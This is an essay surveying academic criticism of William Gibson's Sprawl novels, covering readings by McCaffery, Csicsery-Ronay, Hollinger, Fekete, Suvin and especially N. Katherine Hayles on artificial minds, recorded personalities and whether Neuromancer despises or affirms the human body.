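# Artificial minds, posthumanism and the body in academic criticism of William Gibson's fiction

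## What are Gibson's artificial minds, and how did academics first read them?

William Gibson's first three novels, *Neuromancer* (1984), *Count Zero* (1986) and *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), are the best-known works of cyberpunk, the 1980s science fiction of computer networks, altered bodies and corporate power. Readers call them the Sprawl novels, after the fictional city that stretches from Boston to Atlanta. In these books, artificial intelligences scheme, dead people keep talking as recordings, and the hackers despise the human body. Literary scholars have argued about these themes since the late 1980s, mostly about whether the novels welcome the escape from the body and whether their machines act for themselves.

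### The novels

Case, the hero of *Neuromancer*, is a hacker who stole from his employers. They damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer enter cyberspace to hack. Cyberspace, also called the matrix, is a shared visual representation of all computer data, which users enter through a direct link to the brain. Hackers call the living body "meat", and Case, stranded in the Japanese city of Chiba, experiences his own as a prison.

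An ex-officer named Armitage offers Case a cure in exchange for one job. Armitage's other recruit is Molly, a hired fighter with mirrored lenses over her eyes and blades under her nails. The crew also needs Dixie Flatline, a great dead hacker who taught Case, so they steal his construct, a recorded personality that runs on a computer. The construct jokes, gives advice and breaks into systems. It knows it is dead, and it tells Case it is bothered that nothing bothers it. It wants Case to erase it when the job is over.

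The real employer is Wintermute, an artificial intelligence. It found Colonel Corto, a broken soldier, and gave him a constructed personality called Armitage. Wintermute belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich and half-mad family who live in orbit and spend much of their time in frozen sleep. They have a second machine, Neuromancer, which can copy and keep human personalities. Something in Wintermute's design compels it to join with Neuromancer. It needs people's help because someone must speak a password that it cannot know, and because the union is illegal. The Turing Police forbid artificial intelligences to make themselves more intelligent, and destroy any that try. Their agents arrest Case for conspiring to augment one, and Wintermute kills the agents.

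Neuromancer does not want the union. It traps Case on a simulated beach with a copy of Linda Lee, a girlfriend who was killed in Chiba, and invites him to stay, but he leaves. Molly and Case get the password out of 3Jane Tessier-Ashpool, and the two machines become one mind, which later tells Case that it is now the matrix. When he asks what has changed, it answers, "Things aren't different." It has also detected another being like itself in old signals from Alpha Centauri.

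By *Count Zero*, set some years later, the union has broken up. Parts of the merged mind appear in the matrix as Vodou gods, and another part, in a derelict Tessier-Ashpool station, makes boxes of scraps that sell on Earth as the work of an unknown artist. *Mona Lisa Overdrive* explains that the new mind lost its centre and broke apart when it met its counterpart. The trilogy ends with a small group of dead and simulated people setting off, inside a huge memory device, to visit that counterpart.

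### The casebook

Academic criticism of cyberpunk more or less began with a 1988 double issue of the *Mississippi Review* (47/48), guest-edited by the critic Larry McCaffery. His nine-page introduction, *The Desert of the Real* (McCaffery, 1988), ended with a reference to Jimi Hendrix and an invitation to jack in. McCaffery (1991) turned the issue into a book, *Storming the Reality Studio*, for Duke University Press and expanded the introduction to sixteen pages. De Zwaan (1997), in *Rethinking the Slipstream*, an article on the novelist Kathy Acker's use of *Neuromancer*, still ranked the book as the definitive work on cyberpunk.

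The book is an odd definitive work because so little of it is about any particular novel. Fekete counted its pages in *The Post-Liberal Mind/Body, Postmodern Fiction, and the Case of Cyberpunk SF*, a review published in *Science Fiction Studies* in November 1992. The special issue had 288 pages, with slightly more fiction and poetry (about 150 pages) than criticism (130). The book has 376, and most of them are discussion (236 pages, against 140 of imaginative writing). Only about 88 pages are cyberpunk proper, and *Neuromancer* gets ten. Another 52 or so go to experimental writers such as Thomas Pynchon, Don DeLillo and William Burroughs, mostly in excerpts of two or three pages.

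The discussion keeps all seven essays from the special issue, drops its symposium, and adds a long interview with Gibson and newer essays, including one on him by Darko Suvin. It also has extracts from theorists of postmodernism, these critics' name for a culture of media images and multinational business in which people no longer believe older stories of progress. The extracts include two pages by Jacques Derrida, three by Jean-François Lyotard and ten by Fredric Jameson. Fekete points out that none of these deals with contemporary literature as such.

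N. Katherine Hayles made her argument in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) and was not one of the 1991 contributors, though later debate can make it seem that she was. *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of her book, presents it as an effort to put embodiment, the fact of living as a particular body, back into talk of cybernetics and cyberspace. The critics of 1991 already had the word "posthuman", which they took from the fiction of Bruce Sterling, Gibson's friend and fellow cyberpunk.

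### What the essays claim about machines and minds

McCaffery argues that cyberpunk is a kind of realism. In his view, technology has changed daily life so much that most American novelists no longer describe the world their readers live in, while writers who borrow from science fiction do. He calls their work the "breakthrough realism of our time". He also credits it with "cognitive mapping", Jameson's phrase for art that helps people find their place in an economic system too large for anyone to see. On his reading, fictional artificial minds describe the present, so a novel about a machine that manipulates people is a fairly direct description of life in 1991.

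McCaffery describes the minds themselves in a passage quoted at length in Branwyn's *Storming the Reality Studio*, a short web notice of the book of the same name. He lists the preoccupations of postmodern science fiction, including the contrast of "meat" and metal, the relation between human and computer memory, a paranoid suspicion that some hidden power is steering individuals and governments, and a "mystical sense" that systems of data might merge into new intelligences. Readers of *Neuromancer* will recognise Wintermute in the last two. McCaffery then writes that people copy themselves into images, machines and symbols because they want to live for ever, but produce only "a pathetic parody". He argues that the copies take over human roles and do them well, without love, anger or ambition, and that they suit capitalism better than the originals because they are easier to work with.

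McCaffery's description fits Dixie Flatline almost point by point. He is skilled, obliging and without feeling, and a corporation kept him in storage. The description fits Linda Lee badly, because the woman Case meets on the beach becomes his lover again and seems to have messy passions. The AI Neuromancer tells Case that if she is a ghost, she does not know it. McCaffery has described one kind of copy in the novel but missed the kind that tempts Case most. The difference matters because Case would not be tempted if every copy were as lifeless as Dixie.

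Istvan Csicsery-Ronay's "Cyberpunk and Neuromanticism" is less enthusiastic about the whole movement. In a sentence that de Zwaan takes as an epigraph, he observes that the best-known cyberpunk manifesto presents the school as the reflection of a new culture, which makes it "a paradoxical form of realism". He calls cyberpunk the apotheosis of postmodernism, and Fekete notes that he means this as a complaint about a fiction that has lost its memory. He also criticizes the plots by parodying the standard cyberpunk story in a sentence with bracketed alternatives, part of which Branwyn also reproduced. In the parody, a corporation, a police state or a criminal underworld pursues a sensitive young hero for an implant, a prosthesis or some electronic talent. Artificial intelligence appears in one of the brackets, as a menace that the author could swap for an evil genius without changing anything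 else.

Csicsery-Ronay takes Gibson's machines more seriously than that, however. *The Future Virtual* (Ayling, 2012), a doctoral thesis on the history of cyberpunk criticism, quotes the main passage. In it, Csicsery-Ronay argues that cyberpunk produces some "new situation" out of conditions that have become intolerable for human beings. This may be the start of an evolutionary synthesis of human and machine, or a hallucination so complete that nobody inside it can know what anyone really wants or feels. He considers *Neuromancer*, with its "new cosmic entity", perhaps the only serious attempt at a hopeful version. But he finds the transcendence limited even there, because the world of *Count Zero* is much the same as before.

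That last observation is correct, and it is the most useful point in the early criticism for understanding what the union of the two machines amounts to. The novel builds towards an enormous event, after which the hero buys a new pancreas and goes back to work. Ayling further concludes that individual characters in these books can still outgrow their limits, but humanity as a whole no longer advances. He thinks this would be the best evidence that cyberpunk has left humanism behind, though the critics most eager to prove that point have overlooked it. In *Antimancer*, Csicsery-Ronay (1995) looks for a human answer in the second novel, *Count Zero*. He reads it as an attempt to win back a place for the individual artist from the vortex that *Neuromancer* had ended up affirming, and judges that the attempt fails.

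Veronica Hollinger's "Cybernetic Deconstructions", first published in the journal *Mosaic* in 1990, makes the boldest claim about the human being. She thinks cyberpunk breaks down humanism, by which she means the belief in an essential self that is the same in everybody and separate from its tools. In a passage that Ayling quotes, she lists the alternatives to ordinary human life in *Neuromancer*: hackers with direct mental access to cyberspace, artificial intelligences that live in it, digital constructs of human personalities, and cloned bodies. This is Sterling's "post-humanism with a vengeance". The novel pushes the human body, once the "sacred icon of the essential self", from the centre, just as cyberspace upsets the idea of an unproblematic reality. Hollinger therefore places cyberpunk among a growing number of anti-humanist projects in science fiction.

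Ayling, who declares himself a humanist and a Marxist, thinks this argument misrepresents humanism. Changing the body would refute humanism only if humanists had located the essence of a person in the body. But critics, especially feminist critics, usually accuse humanists of locating it in reason and forgetting the body. "Do the eyeballs make the human?" Ayling asks. He argues that a person who puts on spectacles is still a subject, and that Molly's lenses differ from spectacles only in degree. He cites the film scholar Vivian Sobchack, who wrote that she incorporates her artificial leg and that it does not incorporate her.

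Ayling seems to be right about altered bodies, but Hollinger's list includes more than those, and the example of spectacles doesn't help explain the rest. Dixie's construct is a copy of what Ayling's humanists prize, a working mind with its skills and habits of thought, and other people can own it, steal it and switch it off. Wintermute reasons better than anyone in the book and apparently has no self of its own until the union. Both cases challenge the idea that reason makes the person, and neither involves a prosthesis. Ayling accepts something close to this in *Synners*, a novel by another cyberpunk writer, Pat Cadigan. A digitised man merges with an artificial intelligence in the novel, and Ayling agrees that the machine takes in the human as much as the human takes in the machine.

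The last of the four essays, by David Porush, takes up only three pages in this volume. A sixteen-page version, *Frothing the Synaptic Bath* (1992), came out the next year in *Fiction 2000*, a collection edited by George Slusser and Tom Shippey. The longer version's subtitle, "What Puts the Punk in Cyberpunk", reflects the main aim of the early criticism, which was to define cyberpunk.

### Fekete's objections, and his alternative

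Fekete liked McCaffery's taste but disliked nearly everything he did with it. His main charge is that McCaffery "cannot make up his mind" whether to discuss literature or to make pronouncements about society, and ends up mostly doing the latter. McCaffery holds that postmodern culture is a degrading product of multinational capitalism, but that postmodern literature deserves applause because it exposes the degradation. Fekete finds no argument for treating the two so differently, and he thinks the scheme fixes in advance what any novel can mean. In that scheme, the world is sick, art identifies the sickness, and the critic passes judgment as though unaffected by it.

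The books do not support this very well. Fekete says that Gibson, Sterling and their friends were exuberant fans of the new technology, and that one has to work hard to make radical opponents of them. Elsewhere in the volume, McCaffery admits in a parenthesis that capitalism absorbs its rebels almost at once, then promises to ignore the point. Nicola Nixon attacked cyberpunk's claim to be revolutionary in the same journal that year. The title also annoyed Fekete, who objects that the "reality studio", a phrase from Burroughs, is not something anybody can storm.

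He also complains that the essays, though mostly good, are all overviews at about the same level of abstraction, that they overlap, and that none makes a learned effort to connect the new fiction with earlier science fiction or with American writing at large. He thinks a better book would have had more fiction and "more close-up analysis". This criticism seems fair. Hollinger lists hackers, artificial intelligences, constructs and clones in one sentence as instances of the same thing, but a recording that wants to be erased and a machine that kills in order to grow are very different sorts of mind. Critics need to distinguish between them before they can argue about whether Gibson's machines act for themselves.

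Fekete proposes replacing the realism thesis with the idea in his title. He uses "liberal mind/body" to mean the ordinary modern arrangement, in which each person has one body and one personality and fits new devices around them. Older science fiction, he argues, kept this arrangement. In *Frankenstein* or Isaac Asimov's robot stories, the meeting of human and machine is a single astonishing event in an otherwise familiar world, while in other books it is part of the scenery and makes no real difference to the characters. In cyberpunk, the mixture of person and machine is an everyday fact, and the reader sees it from near the bottom of society, among people who use what they can get. Fekete's first example is Gibson's constructs. People in such fiction, he writes, become strangers to themselves as well as to others, "at least in principle".

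This describes Dixie Flatline better than McCaffery's account does. The theft of a dead man's mind is treated as an ordinary burglary, and Case is soon trading jokes with his old teacher over a hacking console. Case sometimes finds the Flatline disturbing, so the banality is not complete. The idea fits Wintermute and Neuromancer much less well. Their union is the single astonishing event that Fekete assigns to the older tradition. A police force is devoted to preventing it, and characters in the later novels talk of it as the time when everything changed. Gibson seems to have written both kinds of story at once, treating some artificial minds as commodities and others as gods.

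Fekete did not test his idea on a text. He expected the punk half of cyberpunk to date quickly but thought the new picture of mind and body might outlast it. He wrote that whether the novels deliver that picture was a question for a detailed critical discussion that did not yet exist.

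## What does Hayles say Neuromancer does to the body?

Within a year, in the autumn of 1993, N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who also had a degree in chemistry, published an essay in the journal *October* that included a more detailed reading of *Neuromancer*. She revised the essay slightly as the second chapter of *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), where the reading takes up about four of more than three hundred pages. Much of the book is a history of cybernetics, the post-war science of communication and control in animals and machines, and her view of what Gibson does to the body depends on that history.

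### How information lost its body

Hayles began with a passage in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Moravec imagines a robot surgeon that strips away a patient's brain layer by layer, reads the information in each layer and transfers it to a computer. At the end the skull is empty, and the patient wakes up in the machine with his mind unchanged. Hayles thought this a nightmare. She wondered how an intelligent man could believe that a mind could be separated from its body, and why, even if it could, he would expect it to stay the same in such a different medium. In *Posthuman Pleasures*, a review of Hayles's book, Weiss explains that Moravec thinks what makes someone the same person is the pattern and process in his head, and that the machinery supporting them doesn't matter.

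Hayles then noticed the idea in many other places. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had suggested in the 1950s that one could in theory telegraph a human being, and the crew of *Star Trek* regularly travelled that way. She wanted to know how so many people had come to think of information as separate from any material carrier.

Much of Hayles's answer concerns the mathematical theory of information that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s. In this theory, the information in a message depends only on how unlikely the message was, so a message of probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Hayles explains the theory with a reading list example similar to this one. If a teacher announces one book from a list of eight, all equally likely, the announcement carries three bits, and if the list has only one book, it carries none. The number of bits doesn't depend on what the book means or whether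 the teacher announces it by email or on a blackboard.

This definition suits an engineer who has to send messages down a wire. Graham Murphy's review, *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, quotes Hayles's judgment that it was "appropriate and sensible" in its context. She argues that the trouble started when people took it out of that context and began to treat information as something that could flow unchanged from one material to another, for instance from a brain to a computer. The British researcher Donald MacKay proposed an alternative theory that included the change a message makes in the person who receives it. But nobody had a good way to measure what goes on in a receiver's mind, so the Americans kept Shannon's version. If Hayles is right, researchers separated information from bodies because it made the calculations possible, and they discovered nothing about minds by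 doing so.

This grew into an outlook she calls the posthuman, which she defines by four assumptions. The first is that pattern matters more than material form, so having a biological body is an accident of history. The second is that consciousness, which Western thinkers had long treated as the seat of identity, arrived late and plays only a minor part. The third is that the body is the original prosthesis, so people who replace parts of it are only continuing something that began before they were born. The fourth, which she considers the most important, is that humans can join seamlessly with intelligent machines, because there is no essential difference between bodily existence and computer simulation.

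The list describes a view that Hayles found in many places. She rejects its dismissal of the body but accepts much of what it says about consciousness. She doesn't mourn the liberal humanist subject, the autonomous individual who owns himself and acts by his own will. But she thinks liberal thinkers made the same mistake about the body, because they identified the self with the rational mind and treated the body as something it owned. In her account, Moravec's patient therefore takes the liberal tradition to an extreme rather than breaking with it. Hayles hopes for a different posthumanism, in which people use the new machines and still accept that they are mortal and live in a material world.

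### Four pages on Gibson

Hayles's chapter on Gibson contrasts presence with pattern. A physical thing is either present or absent, and only one person can have it at a time. A pattern is an arrangement, which people can copy and share. Hayles thinks daily life was moving from presence to pattern, as money became records in banks' computers and police began using DNA rather than witnesses to tie criminals to crime scenes. She believes some novels show this shift in exaggerated form, and *Neuromancer* is her main example.

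Hayles starts with cyberspace, where only data lies behind the picture, so pattern is "the essential reality, presence an optical illusion". The people who work there come to think of themselves in the same way. Case still has a body, but to him it is meat that keeps his mind going until he can get back into the matrix. Dixie Flatline has "completed the transition that Case's values imply", since he has no body and exists as stored magnetic patterns. Hayles writes that one has "a kind of immortality" as long as the pattern lasts, a conclusion she says Moravec draws openly.

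Her other main piece of evidence is a sentence about Ninsei, the street in Chiba where Case makes his living at the start of the novel. He sees the street as a field of data, and the deals around him as "data made flesh in the mazes of the black market". Hayles takes this to mean that information comes first and physical things derive from it. The same passage compares the matrix to proteins, and in another essay, *The Condition of Virtuality*, she finds the same priority in molecular biology. Biologists say that a body "expresses" the information in its genes, as though the pattern were in control and the flesh merely carried it out. If flesh is only data in another form, she asks, why not go back to the source? Gibson's characters also have a practical motive for leaving the flesh, because their world is crowded and poisoned and a body made of data can't be poisoned.

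The sentence about Ninsei doesn't quite support this reading. It begins by saying that a person had to get "just wasted enough", and into some desperate trouble, to see the street this way. This is how Chiba looks to Case, who is drugged, half hopes that somebody will kill him, and misses the matrix. Hayles says in her opening chapter that the narrator is characterizing the posthuman body, but he is describing a street and its trade. The description is good evidence of Case's homesickness but rather weak evidence of what bodies are in the novel.

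Her most original claims are about technique. She suspects that Gibson was so influential because he built these assumptions into the way he tells a story, and she explains this by contrasting him with Henry James. In the preface to *The Portrait of a Lady*, James compared fiction to a house with a million windows. At each window stands a figure with a pair of eyes, or a field glass, and what he sees depends on where he is standing. James's observer has a body, but Hayles argues that in cyberspace the observer goes through the window and leaves his body behind, so that only a moving viewpoint remains. Gibson shortens "point of view" to "pov", and Hayles treats the pov as a new kind of thing because in cyberspace it "literally is the character", rather than something the character has.

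The other technique concerns the matrix. In mathematics, a matrix is an array of data in which each entry has a place, given by coordinates such as its row and column. It is hard to tell a story about a table of numbers, but coordinates suggest space, so it is easy to picture the array as a landscape. A pov that travels across the landscape adds time, because it reaches one place before another. Hayles notes that Kant considered space and time fundamental to human experience, and she argues that Gibson uses them to join a mind to a mass of data. Once events can happen in sequence, the character can want things, run away and become obsessed.

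This explains very well how Gibson made an adventure out of hacking, which is dull to watch. Hayles is less convincing when she says that a character whose pov is destroyed ceases to exist, both in cyberspace and outside it. Case's brain readings go flat more than once in the novel, and each time he comes back because his body is still alive. He also spends a good part of the book switched into Molly's senses by a device that lets him see what she sees and feel the pain in her leg. He is only a pov there too, but he has her body around him.

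### Dixie Flatline as a test

In Hayles's reading, Dixie is the only character who has gone all the way from flesh to pattern, so he matters a lot to her argument. She writes that he met something in cyberspace that flattened his EEG, and that he then ceased to exist as a physical body. This isn't quite accurate, because he survives the encounter and gets his nickname from it. His heart, a surplus Russian transplant, kills him later. He had refused to replace it because he said he needed its beat for his sense of timing, so the greatest hacker in the book thought his skill in the matrix depended on this part of his body.

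The construct doesn't have that heart, and it is limited in other ways. It runs from read-only memory, so it holds Dixie as he was when he was recorded. When Case disconnects and reconnects it, it doesn't know who he is, and it can remember a conversation only if he links it to a separate memory bank. It is also tied to a physical place. It sits in a corporation's vault, and Molly breaks her leg when she has to break in and carry it out. A few pages before her reading of Gibson, Hayles warns that information "derives its efficacy from the material infrastructures it appears to obscure". She could have used Dixie as an example.

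Dixie also asks Case to erase him. He first tells a story about a fellow prisoner in Siberia. Medics cut off the man's frostbitten thumb, and a month later he lay awake at night because the missing thumb itched. Dixie has lost his whole body, and it bothers him that nothing itches. In an endnote, Murphy cites this request and Case's decision to leave the simulated beach as signs that Gibson is ambivalent about disembodiment, and that critics, including Hayles, may have overlooked this.

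One could defend Hayles by saying that Dixie's unhappiness doesn't prove that he has failed to survive. Case hears his peculiar laugh in the matrix near the end of the novel, so he may have survived for longer than he wanted. But Hayles is explaining why people find it attractive to live on as a pattern, and Dixie, the only character in the book who has tried it and knows that he has, wants to stop. Hayles herself calls disembodied immortality a fantasy, so in this scene Gibson is closer to her than to Moravec, though she doesn't seem to have noticed.

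Murphy also points out that Hayles misquotes the most famous phrase in the novel, writing "consensual illusion" where Gibson calls cyberspace a "consensual hallucination". (She also gets a detail of Greg Bear's *Blood Music* wrong, saying that a scientist swallows the biochips that he injects.) The misquotation makes little difference, because cyberspace consists of data either way, but it does favour her reading. An illusion is a false appearance, and she goes on to say that presence in cyberspace is an illusion. A hallucination happens in somebody's nervous system, so Gibson's word still involves the user's brain.

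### Is her posthumanism still humanist?

Murphy admires the book, but he complains that Hayles puts the body back without asking much about whose body it is. She gives race and gender little attention, and the science fiction writers she relies on are all men. Her pages on *Neuromancer* support his complaint, since they discuss Case and Dixie but never mention Molly, who has the most conspicuous body in the novel.

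Weiss raises a philosophical objection. Hayles set out to mend the split between information and matter, yet she keeps describing the body as noisy, unruly, resistant and always more than anyone can say about it. He thinks this separates pattern from body again. He also thinks she can't do without the resistant body, because she wants people to extend their awareness with electronic devices and nothing else in her theory would stop them from leaving the body behind, as Moravec wants.

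This seems too severe as a verdict on the whole theory. Hayles gives the example of waving goodbye. The wave exists only in a particular hand, while a description of it can go anywhere, and a person can make that distinction without believing in two kinds of substance. But Weiss has found a real weakness in Hayles's reading of Gibson. Hayles sorts the characters by whether they still have presence or are only pattern, and so she overlooks the hardware Dixie needs to speak.

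Weiss also complains that Hayles dismisses the liberal self as a tool of domination without arguing the point, although some psychoanalysts have argued that people need a stable core self. Weiss's other complaint is that Hayles criticizes the cyberneticists for forgetting that observers are part of what they observe, but then relies on cognitive science and evolutionary psychology as if they simply described what the self is. Hayles is aware of this sort of difficulty, and *My First Book and Where It Led* (Hayles, 2025) begins the story of her career with the limits on anyone who describes a field from inside it.

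Cecchetto (2013), in *N. Katherine Hayles and Humanist Technological Posthumanism*, makes the fullest case that Hayles remains a humanist. Hayles holds that people and machines share the work of thinking and that both can be agents. Cecchetto replies that she still judges everything by what it means to human beings. In *My Mother Was a Computer* (2005), she defined materiality as "the constructions of matter that matter for human meaning". When he asked her about this after a lecture, she agreed that meaning has a privileged place in her thought, but said that consciousness is not the only place where meaning arises. Cecchetto also borrows the theorist Cary Wolfe's remark that liberal humanists like to extend their concern to one neglected group after another without changing themselves. On this account, machines are the latest group. Cecchetto finds her politics admirable and isn't sure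 that she ought to give up her ethics, but he objects that she takes them for granted.

Her treatment of *Neuromancer* supports him. She writes at length about people who turn into data, but says nothing about Wintermute and Neuromancer, the two AIs whose union is the plot. That is a reasonable choice in a book about human bodies, but a theory of the union of humans with intelligent machines should also apply to a novel in which the machines want to unite.

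### Machine cognition in the later books

Hayles wrote in 1999 that machines would remain "distinctively different from humans in their embodiments", in a sentence Weiss quotes from her conclusion, and she has since written much more about them. In *Unthought* (2017) she separated cognition from consciousness. She explains the distinction in an interview, *When We Became Posthuman* (Damiani 2025). People sit in a chair or lift a fork to their mouths without thinking about it, and she calls the processing that lets them do this nonconscious cognition. She says it is faster than consciousness and in closer touch with the body. If something can be cognitive without being conscious, bacteria and computers may qualify.

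Hayles (2025), in *Bacteria to AI*, puts human beings, other living things and some computational media into a single framework. Bowden's review, *Hayles, N. Katherine, Bacteria to AI*, stresses how much people already depend on these nonhuman partners, so that in Hayles's view human agency is spread across people and their partners.

Hayles still thinks the body matters. She told Damiani that a language model produces human language without needing to breathe, and therefore has no idea how speaking words aloud affects our emotions. She calls it an entity with "a completely different form of embodiment". In 1999 she worried that people would mistake themselves for patterns without bodies. She now thinks the computer has a kind of body too, which would change her account of Dixie. He would be a man's habits of speech running in the wrong body, rather than a man who has got rid of his body.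 That mismatch might be what Case hears in Dixie's laugh, which he feels as a stab of cold down his spine.

Hayles does not make this argument herself. The three novels she discusses in *Bacteria to AI* are Annalee Newitz's *Autonomous*, Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* and Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, all about conscious robots. In *Unthought* she discussed Tom McCarthy, Peter Watts and Colson Whitehead. She did write about Gibson again in a 2006 essay, "Traumas of Code", but it dealt with *Pattern Recognition* (2003), which is set in the present day and has no artificial minds in it.

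## Do the novels share the hackers' contempt for the body?

Hayles treated Case's view of his body as representative of *Neuromancer* as a whole. Many critics have done the same, and they tend to run together three claims that need different evidence. The first is that Case despises his body, which anyone can check in the text. The second is that Gibson makes leaving the body a pleasure to read about, which depends on his style and on how people have read him. The third, that Gibson approves of leaving the body, doesn't follow from the other two, since a novelist can make a murder thrilling to read about without approving of it.

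### Case's fall

The evidence of contempt comes within a few pages. When Case loses the ability to enter cyberspace, Gibson calls it "the Fall". *Techno-Prosthetic Romantic Futurism*, an essay that compares Gibson with the Romantics, quotes the key sentences, in which Case had lived for "bodiless exultation", the body was meat, and he fell into "the prison of his own flesh". The essay then credits Gibson with suggesting that bodies are now replaceable attachments to the technologies that enhance them.

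But the ellipsis in the quotation replaces a sentence in which Gibson explains that in the bars where Case used to drink, "the elite stance involved a certain relaxed contempt for the flesh". The line about meat therefore reports the pose of a particular set of young men, which Gibson somewhat pointedly calls a "stance".

Case's contempt for the body is sincere. During his exile he dreams of cyberspace and wakes clawing at the mattress for a console that isn't there. Even after his cure he dismisses simstim, the technology he uses to share Molly's senses, as a "meat toy".

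Case's first run after the surgery is probably the happiest moment in the first half of *Neuromancer*. Csicsery-Ronay thinks Gibson lost control of his material in such scenes, much as Milton did with Satan, and made pleasures out of the things he wanted to question. The reader gives up the body's affections along with Case, and it seems "a small price to pay for the ecstasy of communication". The novel's speed is part of the explanation. Gibson told McCaffery, in *An Interview with William Gibson*, that he wrote it in terror of losing the reader's attention and felt he needed "a hook on every page". Csicsery-Ronay argues that people who read at this pace have no time to contemplate anything, so they read by reflex, the way Case hacks. He points to the many computer engineers who took the novel for a picture of something they could build and missed how grim it is.

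He is surely right that the runs are exciting, but Gibson keeps Case's body in view during them. The description of that first run ends in a white-painted loft, with Case's fingers caressing the console and tears running down his face. In the novel's last attack, his hate flows "into his hands", and Gibson attributes his sudden brilliance to "the brain and its vast pharmacy". Case feels as though he has no body, but he feels this through his glands and fingertips, so a reader who enjoys these scenes is enjoying descriptions of a highly excited body.

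### The beach

The main evidence against the contempt comes near the end, on Neuromancer's simulated beach. Case knows that the real Linda Lee is dead, but they make love anyway, and he recognises a strength in her that he had known in Chiba and forgotten. Gibson writes that it belongs to "the meat, the flesh the cowboys mocked". Case, who reads other people's information for a living, admits that this is "a sea of information coded in spiral and pheromone", so intricate that only the body, "in its strong blind way", could ever read it.

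The Marxist critic Darko Suvin quotes the passage at length in *On William Gibson and Cyberpunk SF*, which began as a lecture in Tokyo in June 1988. He compares the beach scene with Case's first night with Molly, when his orgasm flares blue in "a vastness like the matrix". Sex is like cyberspace in that earlier scene, whereas on the beach it takes place in cyberspace and is like an ocean of data. Suvin concludes that cyberspace in the novel is a super-drug that competes with sexual love in intensity. Both give the characters a utopian glimpse of life without the filth and fear of the street. He finds some of this writing very fine, and he notes that in Gibson only the petty criminals are capable of love, while the rulers care only for money or power.

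Suvin still thinks that neither utopia is good enough because both are "privatized". Two lovers can escape the street for a night, and a hacker can ruin one gangster, as the heroes of Gibson's story "Burning Chrome" do, but the corporations carry on as before. Suvin wants a utopia that people could share, in public and in this world, and he says that cyberpunk has no room for one.

If Suvin is right, Case would gain little by choosing his body over the matrix. That is fair to the ending, in which Case goes back to work in the same world. But Suvin treats the two pleasures as more equal than they are. Case comes back from the beach with a different idea of his body, which he never gets from a run in cyberspace. Suvin also says little about the beach being a trap, with Linda as the bait.

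The scene is awkward evidence that Gibson sides with the flesh, because his highest praise for the body is that it contains a great deal of information. The spiral is presumably DNA, and a few lines later sex becomes "the transmission of the old message". Hayles complained that biologists talk as though flesh merely carried out a code, and Gibson writes in much the same way here. The scene also has no physical bodies in it. Linda is a copy, the beach is "a coded model of some stranger's memory", and Case is lying unconscious somewhere else with electrodes on his head. If only a body can read this information, it is unclear what is reading it here.

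Gibson corrects himself mid-sentence when he writes that it belonged, "he knew – he remembered", to the meat. Case is remembering something he learned with Linda when they both had bodies, and the simulation seems to work on him because he has had one. I think this is a better reading than the alternative, that a good enough simulation of a body will do, in which case Moravec was right and nobody needs the flesh. It also fits the way Case gets out. He wakes on the beach to music that he at first takes for his own heartbeat. The music is real. The pilot Maelcum has put headphones on Case's unconscious body, and Case follows the sound away from Linda and back to his body, with its dry mouth.

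Gibson does redescribe the body as data, but as a different sort from the data the hackers steal, copy and sell. What Case finds on the beach is "beyond knowing", and he can reach it only by holding someone, so a hacker couldn't take it away and sell it.

### What Gibson said about it

When Larry McCaffery interviewed Gibson in Vancouver in August 1986, he suggested that beneath the shiny hardware the novels care about people's "meat", the fragile, easily crushed body. Gibson agreed and said, "That's my 'Lawrentian' take on things", referring to D. H. Lawrence, who wrote about sex as a way of knowing that the intellect lacks. He said he almost wanted to give up writing when critics called his books hard and glossy, because his subject was "what being hard and glossy does to you". McCaffery then brought up the beach scene in *Neuromancer*, which Gibson called "the emotional crux of the book,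 its center of gravity".

The magazine that first printed the interview has a copy in its archive that includes neither of these exchanges. Suvin cites the magazine, so he probably picked out the beach scene without prompting from Gibson, which makes their agreement count for more.

Gibson was more direct about Case in *High Tech High Life* (1989), a conversation with the psychologist and LSD advocate Timothy Leary. He said that the key to Case is estrangement from his body, "which it seems to me, he does overcome". In response to complaints that Case never reaches transcendence, Gibson said that he does so on the beach and in his orgasm, when he accepts the meat as "this infinite and complex thing", and that in some ways Case is more human afterwards. Transcendence usually means leaving the body, but Gibson uses the word to describe Case's return to it.

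These remarks are good evidence of what Gibson approves of. Since he considers this scene the centre of his novel, he is unlikely to be recommending escape from the body. However, he was answering his critics some years after writing the book, and in the earlier interview he was replying to a friendly and rather leading suggestion. He also told McCaffery that he had no perspective on *Neuromancer* when he finished it and still had none, and that he never had a clear idea of how it would end.

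Whether Case really changes depends on the novel, and Gibson's opinion can't settle it. Case uses his pay to buy a new pancreas and liver, which undo the surgery that stopped him from getting high, and spends the rest on a new console and a ticket home. He buys organs much as he buys hardware. He plans to enjoy his body, but he has not obviously learned to cherish it. By then, as Suvin points out, there are also two Cases. The second has stayed in cyberspace with Linda, so the novel ends with one version of him living in a body and another living without one.

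An author's intentions are an even poorer guide to what readers enjoy. In the same conversation, Leary told Gibson that readers hooked up to *Neuromancer* already live in its consensual hallucination, which he plainly thought was wonderful. Gibson, who had admitted to McCaffery that people will read whatever they want into a book, answered, "Yeah. In a sense."

### Turner and Virek

Csicsery-Ronay believes that Gibson saw the problem and wrote his second novel to correct it. His essay "Antimancer" begins, "*Count Zero* is penance for *Neuromancer*," and goes through the characters to show how Gibson reversed each part of the first book. The most important reversal for an argument about the body is Turner, a mercenary who helps corporate scientists defect between companies.

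A bomb blows Turner apart in New Delhi on the first page. A surgeon rebuilds him, with eyes and genitals bought on the open market, while he spends three months in a simulated New England boyhood. Case went to his clinic so that he could leave his body again, but Turner wants his body back, and he feels sick and violated when his work requires him to load another man's memories into his brain. On leave in Mexico he meets Allison, who teaches him "the unity of his body". Sex is like going home for Turner, whereas Case's orgasm with Molly was like the matrix.

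Csicsery-Ronay then shows how little Turner has to return to. Parts of his body belonged to strangers, the happy boyhood was an anaesthetic, and Allison turns out to be working for the people who want to use him. Turner values the flesh far more than Case does, but he has no natural, original body to go back to. This seems an advance on the beach scene, because Gibson has now separated the wish to live in one's body from the belief that technology has not touched it.

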